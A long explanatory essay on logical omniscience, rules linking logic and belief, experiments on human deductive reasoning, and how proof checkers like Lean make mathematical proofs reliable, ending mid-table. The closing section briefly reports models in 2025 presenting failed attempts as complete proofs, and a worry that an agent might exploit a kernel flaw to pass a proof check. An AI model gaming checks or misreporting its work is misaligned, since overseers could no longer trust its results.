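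Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, thinks Christensen generalises too quickly from Kelly's case. On this view, an ideally rational agent never breaks a rule of rationality, but no such rule requires calculating faster, just as none requires counting the jellybeans in every jar. Kelly's lapse is a failure because she ought to care whether she is in danger. Following Gilbert Harman, Dogramaci therefore proposes that people must believe a consequence of what they know only if they are or ought to be interested in it, and it is either simple or one they recognise. They may believe many other consequences but need not. Dogramaci likewise replies to Smithies that his argument shows at most that people may believe every logical truth.

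Christensen had also compared omniscience to perfect chess. No human plays perfect chess, but it still shows how far Garry Kasparov falls short. Dogramaci answers that chess players have to move on every turn, whereas believers can often leave a question alone.

Dogramaci's proposal works well for Kelly, because her conclusion is one step away. It works less well for the cellar case. The owner cares about p10, but p10 is nine steps away and so is not a simple consequence. The first step, p2, is simple, but the owner is interested in it only as a way to reach p10. Read strictly, the proposal gives no grounds for criticising an owner who never starts reasoning. Adding that the owner ought to be interested in the steps as well doesn't solve this, because people often can't tell which steps lead anywhere until they have tried them. The proposal therefore needs a further rule for when it is worth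 looking for an answer.

### Logic is not a theory of reasoning

Harman's own objection to the traditional view, in *Change in View* (1986), was that people confuse logic with a theory of reasoning. Logic describes relations between sentences, which hold whether or not anyone believes the sentences. A theory of reasoning should tell people which beliefs to add, keep or give up. Modus ponens is a rule for writing proofs, and a further argument is needed to derive any advice about what to believe from it. This objection does not depend on the reasoner's limitations.

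People should not always believe whatever follows from their beliefs. If an owner's ten beliefs together imply that the cellar floor is wet, but the owner finds it dry, the owner should doubt one of those beliefs rather than conclude that the floor is wet. John Broome also noticed that, because every sentence follows from itself, a rule to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs implies that people ought to believe everything they already believe, including things they picked up carelessly.

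Harman also objected that the advice to believe everything that follows from your beliefs would fill the mind with clutter. In Steinberger's version of the objection, your belief that you are wearing blue socks entails that you are wearing blue socks or Elvis Presley was an alien. Nobody has any use for this belief, and an agent with limited time and memory would be irrational to collect others like it. More memory would make such beliefs easier to store but wouldn't make them more useful.

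### Rules that link logic and belief

John MacFarlane took up Harman's challenge in a conference paper of 2004. He called any rule that connects validity with what people should believe a bridge principle, and listed the options systematically. Such a rule can state what an agent ought to do, may do or merely has some reason to do. It can tell the agent to believe the conclusion or only not to disbelieve it, where disbelieving means holding it to be false and not just having no opinion. And the "ought" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the combination of premises and conclusion, or to the premises and the conclusion separately. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles. Here are four of them, from strict to weak, for a conclusion C that follows from A1 to An:

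| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Believe it | An agent that believes A1 to An ought to believe C |
| Believe it or revise | An agent ought either to believe C or to give up one of A1 to An |
| Don't deny it | An agent ought not to believe A1 to An while disbelieving C |
| Have a reason not to deny it | An agent has some reason, which other reasons can outweigh, not to believe A1 to An while disbelieving C |

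We can apply the first three to the cellar, both before the owner thinks about p10 and after the owner sees the dry floor.

Harman rejected the advice "Believe it." Before the visit, an owner who followed it would have to believe p10, along with a vast number of useless consequences. After the visit, the owner would have to believe that the cellar is flooded while looking at a dry floor.

The rule "believe it or revise" handles the dry floor correctly, because the owner can give up one of the conditionals. But before the visit, an owner who has never considered p10 is already breaking the rule, and so is one who has never considered "p10 or pigs can fly". To comply in the second case, the owner would have to infer the useless disjunction or abandon a perfectly good belief.

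The rule "Don't deny it" avoids the clutter, since the owner can have no opinion about pigs. It also requires the owner to change their mind after the visit. But it never requires anyone to infer anything. An owner who believes all ten premises, is asked whether the cellar is flooded, and forms no opinion has fully complied. The rule also demands more than it seems to, because it forbids every inconsistency of this form, including those that no agent could find.

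One could limit any of these rules to consequences the agent knows about. MacFarlane objected that people study logic to find out what they ought to believe, so what they ought to believe can't depend on the logic they already know. If only known consequences mattered, those who knew the least logic would have the fewest obligations.

Steinberger thinks it was a mistake to search for a single principle, because the tests philosophers apply to such principles conflict. A principle for evaluating beliefs can cover every valid argument, known or not. A principle for guiding the agent has to refer to what follows by the agent's own best estimate. A principle for praise and blame falls between these and covers what one could reasonably expect the agent to see. This division seems right, and it explains why MacFarlane's complaint about ignorance is convincing for evaluations but not for advice,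 since an agent can't act on a consequence it is unaware of. The division still leaves open how to evaluate beliefs that are individually reasonable but jointly inconsistent.

### The preface paradox

An author can reasonably believe each claim in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. If the book makes 100 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each, the probability that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.63. With a credence of 0.95 in each claim, the probability that they are all true drops to about 0.006.

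An author who believes every claim in their book but disbelieves that they are all true violates "Don't deny it". MacFarlane accepted this result, and thought the author has two real obligations, to logic and to modesty, and cannot meet both. Others conclude that the obligation to logic is only a reason, which the evidence of human fallibility can outweigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some go further and hold that believing each claim gives the author no reason to believe that they are all true.

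Replacing belief with credence removes the conflict. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a bridge principle for credences based on a theorem that Ernest Adams popularized. According to the theorem, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion, meaning the probability that it is false, is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This holds because the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities.

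In the book example, the 100 uncertainties of 0.01 add up to 1, so the rule sets no lower limit on the author's credence that every claim is true, and a credence of 0.37 is allowed. But in the cellar example, ten premises at 0.99 require a credence of at least 0.90 in p10.

When the owner sees the dry floor, that credence might drop to 0.02. The uncertainties of the ten premises must then add up to at least 0.98. Like "Believe it or revise", the rule lets the owner choose whether to spread the doubt over all ten or put most of it on one. If nine premises keep a credence of 0.99, the tenth must drop to 0.11 or lower.

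The rule would not have satisfied Harman, because he doubted that ordinary people have numerical credences. He thought a strongly held belief is mostly just one that is hard to give up. The rule also still requires logical omniscience, which the agent cannot reach. A logical truth follows from no premises, so there is no uncertainty to add up, and the agent must give it a credence of 1. Limiting the rule to arguments the agent recognises as valid would avoid this, but MacFarlane's complaint about ignorance would then apply.

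### Is coming closer always better?

Those who defend omniscience as an ideal usually add that people should try to approximate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reflective adult who seems more rational than a young child because the adult checks more beliefs for consistency. But getting closer to an ideal in one respect can make things worse overall. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when a market cannot meet one condition for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may do harm.

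The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose p1 to p5 are true but the conditional "if p5 then p6" is false, and the cellar is dry. An owner who stops at p5 has only one false belief. An owner who keeps going comes closer to deductive closure but acquires five more false beliefs. Consistency isn't a safe guide either, since an owner could restore it by deciding that the dry floor must be an illusion. Niko Kolodny argues that inconsistency is only a symptom of the real fault, which is that at least one of the beliefs lacks support from the evidence. He regards caring about consistency for its own sake as a fetish for "psychic tidiness".

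Julia Staffel gives the most developed defence of approximation in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She measures an agent's incoherence by the distance between its credences and the nearest coherent ones. She argues that moving towards coherence in the right way is guaranteed to benefit an agent, even one that never becomes fully coherent. The agent becomes less open to sure losses from betting, and its credences become more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

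The dry cellar shows what the guarantee is worth. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, takes the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one), squares it and adds up the results, so lower scores are better. Suppose the cellar is dry because exactly one of the conditionals is false, and the owner is willing to bet £1 on each sentence:

| The owner's credences | Guaranteed loss | Brier score |
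|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in each premise, 0.02 in p10 | 88p | 0.98 |
| Halfway to the nearest coherent credences: 0.95 and 0.06 | 44p | 0.93 |
| The nearest coherent credences: 0.91 and 0.10 | none | 0.91 |
| 0.11 in the false conditional, 0.99 in the other premises, 0.02 in p10 | none | 0.01 |
| 0.11 in a true conditional, 0.99 in the other premises, 0.02 in p10 | none | 1.77 |

The score improves at every point on the way from the top row to the third, whichever of the sentences are true. The owner can get this benefit by noticing one conflict and making the smallest change that removes it, without being omniscient or even checking any other beliefs.

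The last two rows are just as coherent as the third, but one is far more accurate and the other is much less accurate than making no change. The smallest change spreads the correction evenly, which makes it safe but also limits how much it helps. It even raises the owner's credence that the cellar is flooded from 0.02 to 0.10, although the floor is dry. To do much better, the owner has to find out which conditional is false, perhaps by walking up the valley to see where the water went.

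## How well do people reason deductively, and what do their errors show?

Suppose an owner used nine conditionals to predict that a cellar would flood, but it stayed dry. The owner now has to find out which conditional is false. To test "If it rains in the hills, the river rises," the owner should look for a case where it rains and the river doesn't rise. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people test conditionals. Most untrained adults choose the wrong tests when the conditional is about letters and numbers, but most choose the right ones when it is about who may drink beer.

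### Testing a rule with four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known experiment of this kind, the selection task, in 1966. Participants see four cards, which show A, K, 4 and 7, and know that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

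The right answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would show that the rule is false, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a version about drinking. In its usual modern form, the cards stand for people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 21. To find out whether everyone is obeying the rule, participants need to check the beer drinker and the 19-year-old. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* gives these results for the drinking version and for an abstract version that Wason and Diana Shapiro used in 1971:

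| Cards chosen | Letters and numbers | Drinking age |
|---|---|---|
| A and 4, or beer and 35 | 45% | 0% |
| A alone, or beer alone | 35% | 20% |
| A, 4 and 7, or beer, 35 and 19 | 7% | 3% |
| A and 7, or beer and 19 (correct) | 4% | 72% |
| Another combination | 9% | 5% |

Later experiments confirm the contrast, though the figures depend on which answers one counts. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and compared the four most common answers. The correct pair made up 19% of these when the rule was abstract, 29% when it concerned everyday matters such as travel, and 64% when it concerned what people may or must do. These percentages overstate how many people succeed, because they leave out everyone who gave a less common answer. In a study of 351 people that Ragni and colleagues reanalysed, only 20 chose the correct pair, which is 9% of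 the 213 who gave one of the common answers but 6% of all participants. Four cards allow sixteen selections, so people choosing at random would have done about as well.

Neither familiarity nor memory of broken rules seems to fully explain why the drinking version is easier. British participants did fairly well with the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car" and with a rule about the postage on sealed letters, but Griggs and Cox could not reproduce either result with American students. A British study in 1981 found that an old postal rule helped only participants old enough to remember it. People may have been recalling cases in which someone had broken the rule, without doing any logic. But people also did well with a rule about checking sales receipts in a department store, though few of them could have had experience of doing this.

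The drinking version also changes the question. Wason asked participants to find out whether a rule was true, while Griggs and Cox asked theirs to find out whether anyone was breaking one. A 19-year-old drinking beer breaks the law but doesn't make it false. The 72% may therefore reflect people's skill at catching rule-breakers more than any general skill at testing conditionals. Some psychologists think the skill at catching rule-breakers evolved separately.

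### Drawing conclusions from "if"

In the selection task, people have to work out for themselves which inferences matter. It is easier to judge an inference that someone else has already written out. Take the conditional "if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library". Adding a second premise gives four simple inferences:

- Modus ponens: she has an essay to write, so she will study late.
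- Modus tollens: she won't study late, so she has no essay to write.
- Affirming the consequent: she will study late, so she has an essay to write.
- Denying the antecedent: she has no essay to write, so she won't study late.

Only modus ponens and modus tollens are valid. She might study late for some other reason, which is why the last two are fallacies.

People accept modus ponens more readily than modus tollens. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, cites a 1979 experiment by Sandra Marcus and Lance Rips in which 98% of responses accepted modus ponens but only 52% accepted modus tollens. Accepting modus tollens also took longer, about 2.9 seconds compared with 1.9. Rips later proposed that people have a built-in mental rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens, so they have to prove it indirectly. Given "If she has an essay, she will study late" and "She will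 not study late", on his account they suppose that she has an essay, infer that she will study late, and notice the contradiction.

The library example comes from a small experiment that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Participants affirmed the consequent 71% of the time and denied the antecedent 46% of the time. When Byrne added "if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library", these rates fell to 13% and 4%. So people can avoid both fallacies when reminded that there are other reasons to study late. They had probably assumed that the essay was the only one.

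Byrne also got people to reject a valid inference. When she added "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", acceptance of modus ponens dropped from 96% to 38%. According to classical logic, rejecting the inference is a mistake, because adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. But the extra sentence gives people a reason to doubt the first conditional, since no one can study in a closed library. If someone's credence in that conditional drops to 0.5, validity requires a credence of only 0.5 in the conclusion. Participants who rejected the inference may have been doubting a premise, as people sensibly do outside the laboratory, rather than misunderstanding "if".

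### Easy and hard syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises about three groups, such as artists, beekeepers and chemists. Each premise takes one of four forms: all A are B, some A are B, no A are B, or some A are not B. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 allow a valid conclusion about the two groups that the premises don't directly connect, assuming every group has at least one member. For the other 37, the right answer is that nothing follows.

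Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Theories of the Syllogism*, combined six sets of results from students in Italy and the United States, who had to formulate their own conclusions. Across the problems, students were right on average about 45% of the time when there was a valid conclusion and 41% when there was none. Choosing at random among the nine possible answers would be right 11% of the time on most problems, and 44% on the few with four valid conclusions.

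A small change of wording can make a problem much harder. 90% of answers correctly linked the chemists and the artists when the premises were "all the beekeepers are artists" and "some of the chemists are beekeepers". Only 1% were correct when the second premise was "none of the chemists is a beekeeper". The correct conclusion is then that some artists are not chemists, because the beekeepers are artists and none of them is a chemist. Nearly four in five answers were instead that no chemist is an artist, or that no artist is a chemist, which overlooks that a chemist could be an artist without keeping bees.

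The order of difficulty was much the same in all six sets of results, but individuals differed widely. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe two earlier samples of twenty students each. Students at a highly selective American university drew valid conclusions 55% of the time, compared with 37% at an Italian university with open admission. The best student in the two samples reached 85% and the worst 15%. An unpublished study also found a strong correlation, about 0.7, between accuracy and working memory capacity, which is how much information a person can keep in mind at once.

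### When the conclusion sounds true

People often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it with premises such as "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive". These premises entail that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Nearly everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

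In most of the experiments the premises appeared in short passages about current affairs. The researchers told participants to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The percentages who said that it did were as follows:

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) | Weighted average |
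|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Participants accepted valid conclusions about 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, but they accepted believable conclusions about 47 points more often than unbelievable ones. They were also more likely to accept an invalid argument for something they believed than a valid argument for something they didn't.

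In the second experiment, 48 people explained their answers, either while solving the problem or afterwards. When the conclusion was valid but unbelievable, 24 of the 25 people who mentioned both premises answered correctly, compared with 5 of the 23 who didn't. When the conclusion was invalid but believable, mentioning both premises gave no such advantage, and 13 of the 17 people who did so still accepted the conclusion. Some of these explanations may be rationalisations, but the pattern makes sense. To reject an invalid argument, people have to think of a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and they have little reason to look for one if they already believe the conclusion.

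More recent experiments have found belief bias again. In the first of two experiments in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), 157 people were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller et al., 2023) extended the finding to political beliefs. According to work that Solaki cites, time pressure makes the bias worse, which suggests that people need time to override their first reaction.

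### Two explanations of the card choices

There are more than a dozen theories of the selection task. According to one of the most developed, people reason with mental models, which are simplified representations of situations in which a statement is true. The obvious model of Wason's rule is a card with a vowel on one side and an even number on the other. People who stop there choose the A, or the A and the 4. To choose the 7, they have to imagine a counterexample, a card with a vowel and an odd number. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose cards in combinations that match either an example of the rule or a counterexample.

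The study of 351 people supports this prediction. The card corresponding to the A was chosen by 69% of them, and the one corresponding to the 4 by 49%. If they had decided about each card separately, about 71 people would have picked exactly those two, but 99 did. Ragni and colleagues simulated 10,000 such experiments with independent choices, and none produced choices as predictable as the real ones. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, summarises a later version of the analysis, which found that people who repeated the task with feedback switched from examples to counterexamples, as one would expect.

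*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) offers a more flattering explanation, in which people treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world and choose the cards likely to be most informative about it. Suppose you want to know whether eating at a new café makes people ill. If few people have eaten there and few are ill, it makes sense to question the café's customers and people who are ill. Questioning healthy people is mostly a waste of time, because hardly any of them will have eaten there.

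A simplified version of their calculation shows how this works for the cards. Suppose that a tenth of the cards in a large pack have vowels and a fifth have even numbers. Either the rule holds for the whole pack or letters and numbers are unrelated, and you think the two are equally likely. If the rule holds, half of the even cards have vowels, compared with a tenth if letters and numbers are unrelated. For odd cards the proportions are zero and a tenth, so turning over the 7 will probably reveal a consonant in either case. On average, turning over the A gives 0.61 bits of information, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The 4 gives 0.15 bits, the 7 gives 0.05 and the K gives 0.01. The 351 participants' choices follow the same order, with 69% choosing the A, 49% the 4, 26% the 7 and 19% the K.

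The calculation also predicts when people should choose different cards. If 70% of the cards have vowels and 80% have even numbers, the 7 becomes the most informative card, at 0.49 bits, and the 4 the least, at 0.03. Psychologists have varied these proportions and found the predicted shift in some experiments but not in others.

The difficulty for this account is that Wason asked about four cards, not a whole pack. Nothing behind the 4 can make the rule false of those four cards, so someone who understands the question learns nothing useful by turning it over. At best, participants were answering a different question well. The mental-model theory seems to explain the combinations of cards people chose better, although Philip Johnson-Laird, one of its originators, also worked on the analyses that favour it. For syllogisms, the theory predicted 95% of the conclusions that people regularly drew,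 but also many that they didn't, and Khemlani and Johnson-Laird concluded that none of the twelve existing theories was adequate.

### Do the errors show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that ordinary people are incompetent at reasoning. He thought that the standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions, much as linguists work out the grammar of English from the sentences that English speakers accept. It would be strange for linguists to conclude that English speakers in general don't know their own grammar. On his view, participants who give wrong answers may have slipped, fallen for a trick or lacked some special training, or the experimenter may have used the wrong standard.

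Cohen was right that a wrong answer doesn't by itself show a lack of competence, as Byrne's experiment illustrates. But the errors are too regular to be slips. Students in Italy and the United States found the same syllogisms hard, and on the hardest ones most of them gave the same wrong answer.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, more often gave the textbook answer on the abstract selection task and on syllogisms in which logic conflicts with belief. Random slips would not produce this pattern. Stanovich and West also argued that if the textbook standard were wrong, it would be odd for the ablest reasoners to follow it most often.

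The correlation between intelligence test scores and deductive reasoning is good evidence against explaining every error as a slip, but weaker evidence that the textbook standard is the right one. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird point out that many intelligence tests contain reasoning problems, so the correlation is hardly surprising. People also don't divide neatly into those who can resist belief bias and those who can't. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues gave each participant two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and correctly accepting one barely predicted accepting the other. Of the 16 people who accepted one particular argument, 9 accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected that argument.

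Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans, who co-authored the 1983 experiments, object to grading participants at all. Choosing A and 4 is wrong by the standard of logic, but may be quite good by the standard of expected information. The philosopher Dewey calls the difficulty of choosing between such standards the arbitration problem. Elqayam and Evans think it has no solution and want psychologists to describe reasoning without judging it. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball reply that psychologists do need standards, and should prefer those that take account of people's goals and limitations. Dewey argues that researchers can't even design a reasoning task without choosing a standard.

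The right standard seems easier to identify for some experiments than for others. Evans and his colleagues told participants to say "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed, so validity is a fair standard for their answers. Those who failed may still reason well in everyday life, where people seldom have to pretend that false premises are true. Despite their errors, the participants in all these experiments clearly meet Cherniak's low standard for having beliefs.

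Gabbay and Woods (2009), in *Fallacies as Cognitive Virtues*, go further and defend some of the errors. Textbooks treat fallacies as attractive mistakes that are common and hard to give up. Gabbay and Woods examine a traditional list of eighteen, including affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, and argue that several are good strategies for agents with little time, information or computing capacity. Their main example is hasty generalisation, drawing a general conclusion from very few cases. Someone who falls ill after one meal at a café and never goes back has generalised hastily, but a proper investigation would take far more effort than finding somewhere else to eat. An individual can also correct such mistakes quickly when something goes wrong, whereas a large institution, despite having more resources, is usually slower to respond.

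That defence of avoiding the café is convincing, but it is harder to extend to the syllogisms, where the participants already had all the information they needed and the researchers had told them to take their time. Belief bias may still be a reasonable habit for someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true, since a bad argument for a true conclusion does little harm. But it is dangerous for anyone who has to check the argument itself. A reader who skims a proof because the theorem sounds right will miss the errors that a check is supposed to find.

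### What counts as human level?

The experiments offer at least three ways to define the human level of deductive reasoning. The first is the typical answer, which is often wrong. In the study of 351 people, the most common choice was the pair corresponding to A and 4, and a program that copied it would fail the task every time.

The best individual's answer is a much higher standard. Some people solve the abstract selection task at the first attempt. The best syllogistic reasoner in the two student samples was right more than twice as often as the average Italian student, but still failed to draw a valid conclusion about one time in seven. The same person is not always best, and specialists such as mathematicians checking proofs have training that these students lacked.

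The third possibility is the answer people reach after discussing a problem. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract selection task to 143 American undergraduates. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75%) of five or six students.

The presence of a good reasoner explains only part of the groups' success. If 9% of students can solve the task alone, about 40% of such groups should contain at least one who can, so the rest of the improvement must have come from the discussion. Discussion probably helps because solutions, like proofs, are easier to check than to find. Once somebody asks what would happen if there were a vowel behind the 7, the others can see why the card matters. Discussion may help less with belief bias, because a group whose members all believe the conclusion is unlikely to look for a counterexample.

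Researchers now give the same problems to language models, and their judgment of a model can depend on which human results they compare it with. A model that solved the abstract selection task half the time would do far better than Moshman and Geil's students working alone, but worse than similar students working in groups.

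## What makes mathematical proof reliable, and can machines meet a stricter test?

Mathematicians practise the most demanding kind of deduction, since one invalid step can leave a theorem unproved. Yet almost none of the proofs they publish are formal derivations, the step-by-step proofs that logicians study. For most of history this made little practical difference, because nobody could have written out a formal derivation of a serious theorem, but in 2026 AI models began to produce them by the hundred.

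### Published proofs and formal derivations

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few sentences. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result must have a prime factor, so the list is missing a prime.

A formal derivation of the same theorem also has to include a definition of the product of a list of numbers, and proofs that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor and that no division leaves a remainder of both 0 and 1. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to derive mathematics from logic in *Principia Mathematica*, needed more than 300 pages to reach a proposition from which 1 + 1 = 2 would follow.

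Published proofs leave out nearly all of this, and depend on readers to fill the gaps and on other papers being right. It's puzzling that they are as reliable as they are, because small chances of error add up over the steps of a long proof, as they do over the claims in a long book.

In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed that a published proof indicates a formal derivation, meaning that it convinces experts such a derivation exists, although nobody writes it down. He wanted to explain why mathematicians agree about proofs much more than other people agree about arguments. Critics reply that mathematicians agreed about Euclid's proof for two thousand years before anyone had defined a formal derivation. Fenner Tanswell added in 2015 that the gaps in a published proof can usually be filled in many ways, so it is unclear which derivation the proof indicates. Azzouni's account also doesn't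 solve the puzzle about long proofs, since a reader who skips steps may believe in a derivation that doesn't exist.

In *Reliability of mathematical inference* (2021), Jeremy Avigad accepts that a correct proof is one that corresponds to a derivation, and asks how people can meet that standard without writing derivations. He answers that mathematicians use methods that are robust to small mistakes. They divide a proof into parts that readers can check separately, try general claims on examples, and approach the same result from several directions. If three independent arguments for a claim each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a thousand.

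The history of the four-colour theorem fits this account. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake that made it invalid. Most of the proof was still useful. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on it when they proved the original theorem in 1976.

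Avigad explains more of mathematicians' reliability than Azzouni does, though he still needs something like Azzouni's idea to say what makes a proof correct. Robust methods make it likely that an accepted theorem is true, but they give much less assurance that every step of its published proof is valid.

### When mathematicians disagree

Matthew Inglis and three colleagues tested how far mathematicians agree in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x, the natural logarithm. The usual rule makes the integral of x^k equal to x^(k+1)/(k+1) plus any constant, but it fails for 1/x, where k is −1, because it would mean dividing by zero. The argument avoids this by choosing −1/(k+1) as the constant, which turns the formula into

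(x^(k+1) − 1)/(k+1).

As k gets closer to −1, this formula gets closer to ln x. For x = 2 and k = −0.99 it gives 0.696, and ln 2 is 0.693.

Of the 109 mathematicians, 27% judged the argument valid and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept their judgment even after the researchers showed them an objection other mathematicians had raised.

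The argument integrates x^k, then lets k approach −1, and assumes without proof that the result is the integral of x^−1. Swapping a limit and an integral in this way is sometimes a mistake. It is valid here, and a careful student could prove it. So the mathematicians were probably disagreeing less about whether the conclusion is true than about how much a proof may leave out. A single argument can't show how often experts disagree about published papers, but it shows that "a competent mathematician would accept it" is not a precise standard, even for half a page of calculus.

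### The Kepler conjecture

Referees may be unable to reach a verdict on a very long proof. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, which he had completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data, which ruled out thousands of possible counterexamples one by one.

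The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had found no serious mistake, but they were exhausted. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

Hales wanted more than the referees' 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof that a computer could check from beginning to end. He estimated that it would take twenty years. He and his collaborators, more than twenty people in all, finished after eleven, in August 2014, and showed that the referees' confidence was justified. They also reorganised the argument and published a list of errors in the original, none of them fatal. Checking the inequalities in the proof took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

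### How a proof checker works

Flyspeck used two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs now use Lean, partly because of Mathlib, its large library of checked mathematics.

In Lean, a proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns a proof of p into a proof of q. Suppose h is a proof of p1 in the cellar example, and c1 to c9 are proofs of the nine conditionals. Applying c1 to h gives a proof of p2, applying c2 to that gives a proof of p3, and nine applications give a proof of p10. To check the result, Lean only has to confirm that each function receives the kind of proof it needs. If someone leaves out c5, c6 receives a proof of p5 when it needs a proof of p6, and Lean rejects the expression. An agent that answers "yes" to every question would therefore fail this test, even though it gets p10 right.

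A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does this checking. Other parts of the program, which may be large and full of mistakes, help people search for proofs. The kernel has to check every proof found this way, so a mistake in those parts, or by whoever wrote the proof, can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. A referee might reasonably be more suspicious of a paper by a careless author, but the kernel applies the same test to a proof by Hales, a student or a language model.

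The kernel itself still has to work correctly. In August 2026, Lean's developers fixed errors that could have let a false proof through. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says the errors were found by AI agents, which have become very good at finding such flaws. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a kernel flaw to avoid the work. Lean developer Joachim Breitner, who describes the episode in *Riemann con leche* (2026), had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to.

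The developers' main remedy is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. These are unlikely to share a mistake, so Avigad's point about independent arguments applies here too. Breitner also supervised Anthropic's model Claude in writing a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel cannot accept a false theorem. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Some trust is therefore still necessary, but far less than a referee must place in a 300-page paper.

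### AI and the stricter test

In early 2025, language models were good at calculating answers but poor at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for schoolchildren, and had experts grade the written solutions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%. The models usually presented their failed attempts as complete proofs.

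AI systems improved quickly. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By October, someone had used AI-written Lean code to settle a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to a timeline kept by the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an unreleased model on open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 372 problems and found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

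OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof, as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One sign error is only one piece of evidence, but Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake, which a tired referee can miss.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had put forward in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply at particular moments, and the conjecture limits how sharply they can focus on average over a period of time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October, and it had been formalised in Lean by the next day, whereas formalising Hales's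 proof had taken eleven years. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October and announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided the search, starting from a simpler problem, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge released only the Lean code, with no ordinary paper for referees to read.

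The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, each of which rules out a different way for the proof to fail:

| Possible failure | What the community did |
|---|---|
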